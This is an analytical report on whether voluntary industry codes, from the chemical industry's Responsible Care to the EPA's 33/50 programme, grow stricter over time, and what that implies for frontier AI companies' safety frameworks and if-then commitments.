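# Whether voluntary industry codes tighten over time, and what that suggests for frontier AI

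## What it means for a voluntary code to tighten

A voluntary code is a set of rules that companies adopt, alone or as a group, without being legally required to. Between 1989 and 1994, the American trade associations for chemicals, oil, textiles and paper all introduced codes on environmental management, and other industries under public pressure have done much the same. The first version tends to be modest. A company promises to have a policy or to report on its own progress, and industry leaders say that this is only a start and that stricter rules will come once members have learned how to comply. Since 2023, frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have made a similar promise about their safety policies. This report is about whether the stricter rules follow.

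People who disagree about whether voluntary codes tighten are often measuring different things, such as new clauses, inspections or pollution. In this report, tightening means making a code's requirements, checks or penalties stricter, and loosening means removing or weakening any of them. Neither term implies that outcomes, such as pollution levels, improved.

### Who writes, checks and enforces a code

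A company can write a code for itself, and a trade association or campaign group can write one for a whole industry. McAllister calls it "private regulation" when private actors make, carry out and enforce the rules. Governments write voluntary programmes too. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016) studied one called 33/50, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. Companies that joined pledged to cut their discharges of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995.

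Trade associations are in an awkward position as regulators. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that executives from the member companies sit on the board that sets the rules, and that members' dues pay for the staff. A company that dislikes a new requirement can resign and stop paying dues.

Nash ranks the available checks from weakest to strongest: companies monitor themselves, report to the association, invite other companies to verify their compliance, submit to compulsory verification by an outside body, and have their results reviewed by the public. Penalties range from peer pressure through expulsion to fines. Two of the stronger measures are third-party certification, in which an outside body checks compliance and gives a pass or fail result, and exclusion, which removes a non-complying company from something it needs, such as a market, a licence or insurance. Expulsion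 from a trade association counts as exclusion only if the company needs to be a member. Without either measure, a company can free ride by benefiting from the code's reputation while avoiding the cost of complying. Pressure can also come from outside the code through the threat of law, which is companies' belief that regulation will follow if they do not act themselves.

The US National Association of Chemical Distributors' code moved a long way up these scales in seven years. The 1991 code began with self-assessments, the first due in July 1992, and the board suspended several companies that missed the deadline. From October 1994 members had to mail their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and the association expelled three companies that refused. In May 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside contractor, and nine more companies lost their membership rather than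 let the auditors in. The association never published their names.

### Rules, practice and outcome

A code can tighten at any of three levels: the written rules, what companies do, or the outcome in the world. It can tighten at one level without changing at another.

Even the written rules are hard to score. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) notes that scholars disagreed about whether codes were getting stricter partly because they meant different things by "strict". The paper separates scope (which issues the rules cover), prescriptiveness (how far the rules demand specific action) and performance levels (where a limit sits, such as the largest area a logger may clear at once). It then compares two rival American forestry codes, one founded by environmental groups and the other by the forest industry's own association, on 48 issues from 2008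 to 2016. Scope hardly changed in either code. Prescriptiveness rose in both, but more in the environmental groups' code. The additions to that code were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the industry code's additions may even have benefited the companies that followed them. A longer rulebook is therefore weak evidence of tightening by itself, because an industry can add the requirements that burden its companies least.

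Judge-Lord and colleagues deliberately left out auditing and enforcement, where the second level begins. The distributors' compulsory audits established that a company had its management practices in place, but not how well they worked. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Some chemical manufacturers thought this was too little and negotiated an additional inspection, optional for distributors, that described how workers actually unloaded the trucks.

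The third level can part company with both of the others, as an invented case shows. Ten dye works stand on one river and each releases 100 tonnes of salts into it a year, 1,000 tonnes in all. Their association adopts a code that asks for a written plan. Two years later it demands a 25% cut in salts per metre of cloth, and two years after that it sends in outside auditors. Eight works comply fully. Their business is growing, though, and they now make 20% more cloth, so each releases 90 tonnes (100 × 0.75 × 1.2), or 720 tonnes together. The other two resigned when the auditors came. They changed nothing about their process, picked up customers by charging less, and now make 40% more cloth, which adds 280 tonnes. The river still receives 1,000 tonnes a year. The rules are much stricter, the members' practice really has improved, and the fish are no better off. (Without the code the river might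 have been worse, which is a separate question and usually a harder one.)

### Five fates of a code

A code that starts modestly can go five ways.

| Fate | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | The code tightens in steps, and nobody later reverses them | Successive dated versions, each stricter than the one before, with no requirement deleted and no drop in checking |
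| Stall | The code stays in force but stops getting stricter | Promised review dates that pass without a stricter text; the same checks and penalties year after year |
| Loosening | Someone removes or weakens a requirement, a check or a penalty | A clause-by-clause comparison of versions; fewer audits or wider exemptions under an unchanged text |
| Collapse | Companies stop following the code, or its sponsor stops running it | Mass resignations; a last audit with no successor; known breaches that nobody acts on |
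| Conversion into law | The code's content becomes a legal duty | A statute or regulation that cites the code or copies its terms, and a drafting record that shows where the terms came from |

These terms describe only the direction of change, so a stalled code may be adequate if its first version was strict enough. A finding that a code has ratcheted is always provisional, since the next revision could undo the tightening. The distributors' code ratcheted in its checks up to 2000, which is as far as Nash followed it, and nobody had yet measured its effect on the environment. One revision can also tighten a check while loosening a requirement, in which case reporting both changes is more informative than declaring a net result.

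A code can have several of these outcomes in turn. *How Due Diligence Transforms Private Sustainability Governance* (Marx and Otteburn, 2026) describes a shift in global supply chains from voluntary corporate responsibility towards laws that oblige companies to identify and prevent harm. This is broadly what conversion looks like, but a law on the same subject as an earlier code is not enough to prove it, because legislators may have written the law without drawing on the code. Some programmes also fit the table badly. The EPA ended 33/50 in 1995, the year of its final target, so "collapse" would be a poor description.

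### Frontier safety frameworks and the incremental argument

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards. It consists largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to add a named safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a named capability.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The capability is coaching a malicious person through the production and release of a catastrophically damaging weapon, typically a chemical or biological one. The model would give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10% chance of success. If a model can do that, its developer may release it only if even determined users reliably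 fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the danger can agree on the promise, since it requires real safeguards soon if such a model is imminent and little beyond testing if it never comes.

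Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such framework from a major AI company in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1, and Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic committed to testing for the next level every three months and whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It would pause training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what its security measures could handle. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

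The gap was deliberate and reflected an argument about how strict rules come into being. Anthropic (2026) describes what the company hoped for in 2023. The account is retrospective, but it is consistent with what its chief executive told governments that November in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*.

The argument starts from what a company can already do. If safeguards are a condition of launching a product, managers have to hire the people who build them. Amodei reported that the security and testing teams had greatly increased their hiring to be ready for ASL-3. Rules for systems that do not exist yet would be guesswork, so the company writes them when it is closer to building those systems and knows more. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues more generally that putting out early versions and revising them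 may be the best chance of reducing risk fast enough. Similarly, Google DeepMind left the matching of safeguards to capabilities for a later version of its framework, and OpenAI labelled its framework "Beta".

Next, rivals copy the policy. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* told the British government that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Law comes last. A model that crossed a threshold would provide evidence to help persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic expected to need their help by then, because some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be beyond any one company. Amodei called these policies a prototype for regulation but said they could not replace it. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky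 gave rough dates for the sequence: one to two years of voluntary experiment, then formal standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps as soon as about two years from September 2024.

How firmly a code commits to tightening depends on what its first text fixes in advance. The EPA wrote the second, stricter target of 33/50 into the original pledge, with a number and a date. Anthropic specified when it would have to write the next rule but not what the rule would require, so the company that had to comply with ASL-4 would also decide what ASL-4 demanded. It did make the policy somewhat harder to weaken. The board had to approve any change after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic ruled out using a rival's equally dangerous model as an excuse. But it anticipated a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state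 racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and the board could amend everything else. The company has since revised the policy repeatedly, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

Sympathetic readers had doubts from the beginning. Karnofsky wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so he thinks the scheme depends on its last step, law. A commenter on Amodei's remarks objected that a race to the top in safety measures "still allows a race to AGI in the first place". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most tasks.

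### How cases can mislead

Older codes offer a way to test the incremental argument, but scholars disagree about what they show. Grabs, Auld and Cashore observe in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars of private governance reach widely divergent answers from the same evidence. The choice of cases probably explains some of this disagreement. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had an environmental code, and the two studies of results she describes both concern the most famous one, the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Much less has been written about codes that ended early.

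*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a report by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, scores 161 voluntary schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many companies took part. Of these schemes, 82% did poorly on at least one measure. The RSPB campaigns for environmental law, so it had a stake in the answer, and it could include only schemes with enough published information. The figure is still a useful check on conclusions drawn from a handful of well-known successes. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had scores on all three measures, but the missing scores are more likely to make the 82% too low than too high.

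Companies that join a code also differ from those that stay out. Andrew King reports in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that members of Responsible Care had worse environmental performance than chemical companies outside it. The code may have done harm, or companies with bad records may just have had more reason to join. Where the cleanest companies join first, the same comparison makes the code look more effective than it is. Tracking each company from before it joined is better, but it still misleads if companies join just when they were going to change anyway. This is plausible because industries often start such programmes after an environmental disaster (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), and a disaster also brings pressure from regulators, insurers and lawyers.

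Improvements made under a voluntary code may be due to a law instead. Companies in 33/50 measured their cuts in toxic releases from 1988, three years before the programme existed, so whatever they had already achieved by 1991 counted towards the pledge. Federal law had meanwhile begun to make factories publish their toxic releases, which gave them a strong reason to cut with or without a pledge. Mazurek compared the government's own figures for 33/50 and two other American programmes with independent studies, a check that few codes have had. The RSPB could not attribute the changes it saw to the scheme in the vast majority of the schemes it counted.

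## Why companies would accept stricter rules, and why they would not

A stricter code usually costs its members money, so later tightening depends on companies getting something in return. The two rewards that economists and political scientists have studied most are avoiding a law and gaining a better reputation. Either reward could lead companies to tighten a code for a while, but could also lead them to stop tightening it or to loosen it.

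### Buying off a law

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The company's expected loss is 40, so it gains by accepting any code that costs less than 40 and removes the threat altogether. A code that only halves the chance of the law is worth 20. If the chance of the law falls to 10%, the company will accept a cost of at most 10 for a code that removes the threat. Companies would therefore accept stricter codes when the threat grows and only weaker ones when it shrinks, which gives no reason to expect a code to tighten steadily unless the threat keeps growing.

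*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluting company that bargain over a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. With a single company in the model, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and a higher probability of legislation generally produces a larger cut in pollution. With several companies, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

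*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models companies that face pressure from the public instead of a regulator. The companies first choose how far to cut pollution. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Because organising takes time and money, they may settle for a smaller voluntary cut than a law would bring. If it takes so much that no campaign will come, companies do nothing. As it takes less, companies have to make larger voluntary cuts. If it takes too little, they may abandon the voluntary route, because satisfying the public would cost more than fighting the law.

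Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American states from 1987 to 1992, using releases of the 17 chemicals that 33/50 covered. Factories released less per dollar of goods in states where more people belonged to two large environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a reduction of about 5% of the average release rate. Membership is only a rough stand-in for the threat of regulation, because the same groups can also sue or embarrass companies.

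The 40% example gives the most a company would pay, but not what campaigners would demand, which also rises with the threat. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) combines the two. If a law would require a cut of M and passes with probability p, and a campaign costs the campaigners k, the industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily cutting M − k/p. The cost to the industry is the square of the cut. The table uses invented numbers, with M set at 50 tonnes and k equivalent to giving up 5 tonnes of cuts.

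| Chance that the law passes | Cut needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of facing the law | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 tonnes | 0 | 0, since nobody campaigns | Nothing |
| 15% | 17 tonnes | 278 | 375 | Cuts 17 tonnes |
| 50% | 40 tonnes | 1,600 | 1,250 | Nothing, and takes its chances |
| 80% | 44 tonnes | 1,914 | 2,000 | Cuts 44 tonnes |

So a growing threat can end a code before a still larger one brings it back. This makes the theory harder to refute, because it also fits a code that disappears just as a bill gains support. Lyon and Maxwell also found that an industry unsure how easily its critics can organise may do more than it needs to as a precaution. They suggest this explains cases such as the Chicago Climate Exchange, in which 28 large companies promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2006 while the American government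 was rejecting mandatory limits.

Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. Glachant (2004) modelled a polluter that lobbies the legislature threatening it, and found that voluntary agreements never reach the socially best level of pollution control, though they sometimes do better than the law would have done. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raises the less hopeful possibility that a government may sponsor a weak voluntary programme because political opposition has already ruled out a tax. With no strong measure coming, there is little reason to expect such a programme to tighten.

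### Selling a reputation

A code can also pay for itself by improving its members' reputations. Customers, lenders and regulators might reward cleaner companies if they could tell which ones they were. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary environmental programme as a club whose label provides that information. Economists would call the label a club good, meaning that one member's use of it leaves just as much for the others, and the club can stop non-members from using it. Most of the cost of membership comes from following the rules.

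Stricter rules make a label more informative about a company, but fewer companies think it worth qualifying for. A label is more useful when many companies use it, though if every company carries it, it no longer identifies the good ones. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, found the same tension between attracting members and upholding standards in EPA-run programmes. On this theory, a code should tighten until the next step would lose more value through departing members than it adds, and then stall until the public starts to care more. LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings, partly avoids the trade-off by offering four levels, from Certified to Platinum. Such a scheme can make its top level harder to reach without losing the members at the bottom.

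The public and companies both have to trust the club's sponsor. Reputations change slowly, so a sponsor known for strictness could quietly dilute the rules and keep its reputation for some time. Potoski and Prakash think the public may be especially suspicious of trade associations for this reason. Companies worry instead that the sponsor could tighten the rules once they have spent money to join and it has become expensive to leave. Companies that see this coming may never join.

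That is a problem for an industry that starts with modest rules and promises to tighten them. Some companies the code needs may stay out if they believe the promise, but the promise does little for the industry's reputation if nobody believes it. If the later steps are announced in advance, as the EPA did with the second target of 33/50, companies at least know what they are joining.

### Joining for cover

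Companies in an industry partly share a reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the shares of other chemical companies fell as well. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government already saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. A bad shared reputation gives the better companies a reason to make the worse ones improve, but it also tempts companies to free ride on the efforts of others.

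Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why a code may attract poor performers. Membership works somewhat like insurance, because a company that follows its industry's standard practices can argue in court that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its record is poor. This protection is most valuable to the companies that expect to need it. Unless somebody checks on members, poor performers therefore join to get the protection, which economists call adverse selection. Once protected, they also have less reason to be careful (moral hazard). Membership then becomes less valuable to the companies whose good records gave it value.

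Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes across more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme had adverse selection, meaning that dirtier firms were more likely to join, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Lenox suggests expulsion as a likely reason for the difference, but four programmes are too few to rule out others.

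If the explanation is right, a code that introduces real checks may lose members and be better for it. Checking this would require knowing how the companies that left had been performing, not just how many left.

### Why a better code can be harder to enforce

In a hypothetical industry, ten companies share a reputation. Complying with a code costs each company 10 and raises every company's benefit, including its own, by 2.5. If all ten comply, each receives 25 and is left with 15 after costs. A company that secretly cheats saves 10 and loses only the 2.5 its own compliance would have brought it, so it is 7.5 better off. If inspectors catch half of the cheats, the penalty must exceed 15 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

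The association now tightens the code. Complying costs 20, and each complying company adds 4 to everyone's benefit. If all ten comply, each nets 20 (40 − 20), which is more than before. But a company that cheats now gains 16 (20 − 4). To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught, which comes to 32 at the same rate of detection.

Suppose the penalty had been 20 all along. That would deter cheating under the first code, where a cheat expects to lose 10 and gain 7.5, but not under the second, where the cheat still expects to lose 10 but gains 16. If every company makes the same calculation, they all cheat and the shared benefit disappears. The association could keep the penalty at 20 if it caught more than 80% of cheats, but it would have to pay for far more inspection. An industry can therefore have a genuine interest in a stricter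 code and still be wrong to adopt one before it can enforce it.

It is hard for a trade association to impose large penalties. Lenox notes that fines are likely to worry competition authorities, and that American antitrust law forbids companies to punish a rival by jointly boycotting it or raising the prices it pays. A member can also escape any penalty by resigning, so the largest penalty an association can impose is roughly the value of membership. That value is zero if outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation as much as members do. In the example, staying in the first code beats resigning only if more than a third of the benefit goes to members alone. For the stricter code, that share must exceed 44%.

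Companies can sustain some restraint without penalties. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies acting separately may make small voluntary cuts when each knows that its own defection would trigger legislation. These cuts are smaller than the industry would choose if it acted together, so free riding limits how strict a code can become but does not necessarily destroy it. Lenox found that large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont kept supporting Responsible Care even though others contributed little, probably because they had the most to gain from the industry's reputation.

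### Pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to model a race between two AI developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Finishing first brings a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model repeats this race among pairs drawn from a population of developers, who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

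Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast. If the probability of disaster is above about 78%, developers come to take precautions on their own. Below about 33%, two competing developers both earn more on average by skipping them. Between those figures, both would do better if both took precautions, but the population drifts towards skipping them.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers sign a safety pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. Either the rival or an outside institution can then penalize a developer that signs and cheats by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty. In the middle range, this generally produced more safety than penalties without pledges, and below 33% it left developers free to take risks. This is because most signers take precautions only when their rival has signed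 too, so a developer that refuses to sign no longer races against a slower opponent. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

The model favors pledges by assuming that developers can see when a rival has cheated. It also counts only the developers' own losses, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can seem worth taking. Including harm to everyone else would shrink the range in which recklessness is worthwhile. The result supports the view that voluntary commitments need sanctions, but it has no bearing on whether they get stricter, because the model's pledge has a single fixed level of safety. Real policies can also differ from the model's conditional pledge. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, ruled out using a rival's equally dangerous AI model as an excuse, which is admirable but gives a reckless rival the advantage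 of a slower opponent.

### Rankings that move the standard

The theories discussed so far treat each new rule as something an industry has to be pushed or paid to accept. In *Ratcheting Labor Standards*, Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung (2000) proposed a system in which the standard would rise routinely. They meant it for factories around the world that supply large brands. Nobody knew how much these factories could improve, and a fixed rule might be too weak in one country and unworkable in another.

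Under the proposal, a company reports its wages, hours and working conditions to a certified monitor. The monitor ranks it against other companies on how well it treats workers now and how fast it is improving, and publishes the ranking along with the method. Regulators can base the minimum standard on what the best companies achieve, since that shows what is possible, and the minimum rises as those companies improve. Monitors also compete, and a company that is proud of its factories wants a demanding one because praise from a lenient monitor means little.

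Sabel and colleagues knew that monitors could be captured: a company with no interest in its workers could adopt a vague code and hire a compliant monitor to certify its good intentions. Publishing the monitors' methods is meant to expose this, but it works only if consumers, campaigners and governments read the results and act on them. The paper proposes a design with partial precedents, so it shows how a ratchet could work but not whether companies would accept one.

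The legal scholar Ian Ayres, in *Monetize Labor Practices*, doubted that companies would cooperate. He argued that the proposal offers no safe harbour, meaning a level of conduct at which a company is free from criticism, and that employers will be less willing to cooperate if they sense that nothing they do will ever be enough. A similar fear keeps companies out of Potoski and Prakash's clubs. Ayres also thought the rankings were too vague for shoppers to trust and preferred a plain number, such as the average hourly labour cost behind a pair of shoes. He accepted that disclosing such numbers might lower standards if buyers decided that some workers were earning too much.

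### What could keep a step in place

A company that accepts a stricter code may want to undo it if the threat of law later weakens. In the earlier example, a company accepted a code costing 40 when the threat of law was at 40%. If the threat drops to 10%, the code is worth only 10 to the company. If the 40 is a yearly expense, the company will want to loosen the code. But if 35 of it went into a new plant and only 5 into running costs, dropping the code would save 5 and bring back an expected loss of 10. The company would then keep the code, even though it would not have adopted it under the weaker threat.

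The threat models include sunk costs of this kind. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding and say in a note that the cuts would otherwise have no strategic effect. This severely limits how far the theory applies to codes that consist of written promises, because campaigners have little reason to stop campaigning in return for a policy that the company can rewrite next year.

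Equipment is one way to bind a company, and the same paper mentions two others. A logging company can sell an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it cuts trees, so that the rules are enforced by an outsider who gains nothing by relaxing them. Or a company can advertise its cleaner methods so heavily that it would lose customers if it abandoned them. Advertising is the weaker of the two because customers have to notice the change, and a company that dilutes its standards quietly is trying to prevent that. A government could also turn the rules into law, which would take the decision away from the companies, though a later legislature could repeal it.

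### Predictions that the cases can test

| Account | The code should tighten when | It should stall or loosen when |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | A law becomes more likely, or campaigning gets cheaper | The bill fails or public attention moves on, unless the costs are already sunk |
| Club reputation | Customers, lenders or regulators reward the label more | The next step would drive away more value than it adds |
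| Adverse selection | The sponsor checks members and expels those who fail | Poor performers can join and stay without changing |
| Public rankings | Outsiders can compare companies, and the leaders keep improving | Monitors are lenient, or nobody acts on the rankings |
| Free riding | Detection or penalties rise along with the requirements | Requirements rise and enforcement stays where it was |

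The accounts differ most usefully on what should happen after a threat of law fades. If companies adopted codes only to avoid a law, codes made of yearly expenses and written promises should loosen within a few years, while those that required new equipment should hold. A code that keeps tightening without such a threat would instead support the explanations based on reputation or rankings, particularly if its members can point to customers who insist on it. The free-riding example implies that a sponsor should strengthen its checks before its requirements, or at the same time. If it tightens the requirements first, compliance should fall even as the rulebook improves. Evidence that codes weaken support for laws would complicate these predictions, because a successful code would then reduce the threat that produced it.

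## Self-assessment and outside certification in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, is a good test of these predictions because its way of checking compliance changed substantially. In the United States, members assessed themselves for about fifteen years before their trade association required them to hire outside auditors. Researchers could also track members' pollution because American factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987.

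### From a statement of intent to a condition of membership

The code began in Canada. After a chemical factory exploded in Seveso, Italy, in 1976, a run of widely reported accidents undermined public confidence in the industry. Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by the industry as a whole. As Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) recount in *Responsible Care*, the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page policy in 1979 that bound nobody. A dozen companies signed it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat it as the standard of proper care after an accident. (Lenox's argument that membership protects a company in court points the other way.)

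The Bhopal disaster in 1984 and a poll that revealed wide public distrust led the Canadian association to make commitment to the policy a condition of membership that year. It also hoped to forestall regulation, because the federal government was reviewing its law on environmental contaminants and company leaders had watched rules multiply in the United States. Six groups of industry experts then wrote detailed codes of practice with 152 elements. Each code went through six or seven drafts on average before a panel of 12 outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, agreed to it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association in the United States, dates the launch to 1985 in *American Chemistry Congratulates Canada on 40 Years of Responsible Care* (2025).

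The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, took up the programme a few years later. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) gives the year as 1988, while *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) dates its ratification by members to October 1989. The motive was much the same as in Canada. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Members had to adopt the programme or leave the association. By the late 1990s there were about 180 of them, and they made most of the industry's output.

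### How members graded themselves

The American version had six codes with over 100 management practices, covering areas such as emergency planning, pollution prevention and how customers handled products. The codes specified what procedures and staff a company should have, but not what results it should achieve. The pollution prevention code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

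Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. At first companies had no deadline for finishing, and Nash reports that only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how any particular company was doing. One member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Enforcement did become somewhat firmer. In 1996 the association's board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began to disclose the names of the slowest companies to one of its committees. Board members and staff contacted those companies and urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association expelled nobody. In June 2000 it decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them, but the public did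 not see it.

Members could also invite a verification team made up mostly of managers from other chemical companies, with at least one person from the local community. About half had done so by July 2000. Like the distributors' auditors, the teams checked that procedures existed but not how well they worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

The Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested the programme's openness more directly in 1992 by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In a repeat in 1998, only a quarter were willing and able to provide the information.

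The Canadian association was a little stricter. It had fewer companies to manage, about 70, and their chief executives met every quarter in regional groups, where they had to account for their progress to their peers. In 1994 it began sending every company a verification team that included a local resident and a member of the outside panel. It asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach. But membership did not guarantee good conduct even there. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty to that date under Canada's federal environmental laws.

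Companies responded to the code in widely different ways. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized American members, some of which did little more than write down what they already did, while others called the code a new way of thinking. But all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the firms that carried their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Manufacturers would not expel one another, but they were willing to stop doing business with a distributor, which helps explain why the chemical distributors' own code tightened so quickly in the 1990s.

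### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox published a test of the code's results in 2000. They compared members' reported toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 with those of the rest of the chemical industry. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

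Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those that require emergency reporting under federal law at smaller spill sizes. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below what they estimated was normal for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry that year. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

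Members' scores improved more slowly than other companies'. After King and Lenox allowed for size, initial pollution, type of business and public visibility, the difference was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. Members had also been dirtier to begin with. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to belong, as adverse selection would predict, and so were companies with famous names. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised.)

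When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, to remove any lasting differences between companies, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer distinguishable from zero. This comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

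In their figures, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. The code may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, which then had to clean up. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the code look worse than it was. Members might also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

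In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They looked for a factor that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local politicians pressed Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code would cost Dow less because it would already have to do some of the work. Once Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would also be a member's plant, but the pressure in New Jersey would give Dow no separate reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana then changed, the code would be the likely cause.

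This works only if lessons from one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another. That assumption is awkward because the programme is meant to spread good practice, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on it. For companies with a single plant, they had to use other information, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution on average. In several of its calculations, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher at members' plants than at similar plants outside the code. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and pollution intensity by 15.1%. Those two estimates are close, so the choice between total pollution and intensity explains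 little of the gap between the two versions. Most of the gap probably comes from the extra plants and changes in method, so the exact size of the increase deserves less weight than its direction.

The 15.9% increase is relative to similar plants, so members' pollution was not necessarily rising. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year on average, which put members roughly four years behind where they would otherwise have been. In the working paper, the code led a small group of plants to pollute less and a much larger group to pollute more.

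### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The 2,963 plants in the study had 304 such accidents between 1988 and 2001. Before any correction, members had more accidents, with 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for the kind of company that joins, the economists estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the code and 1.32 with it, a cut of 69%.

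The correction depends on a group of hazardous air pollutants that federal rules require plants to control. A company that releases mostly these pollutants has to reduce them anyway, so it can join the code and gain the publicity with little extra effort. The equipment that burns or absorbs the pollutants doesn't stop a worker from falling or a tank from overheating. So if companies that were more likely to join for this reason also had fewer accidents, the code is probably the cause.

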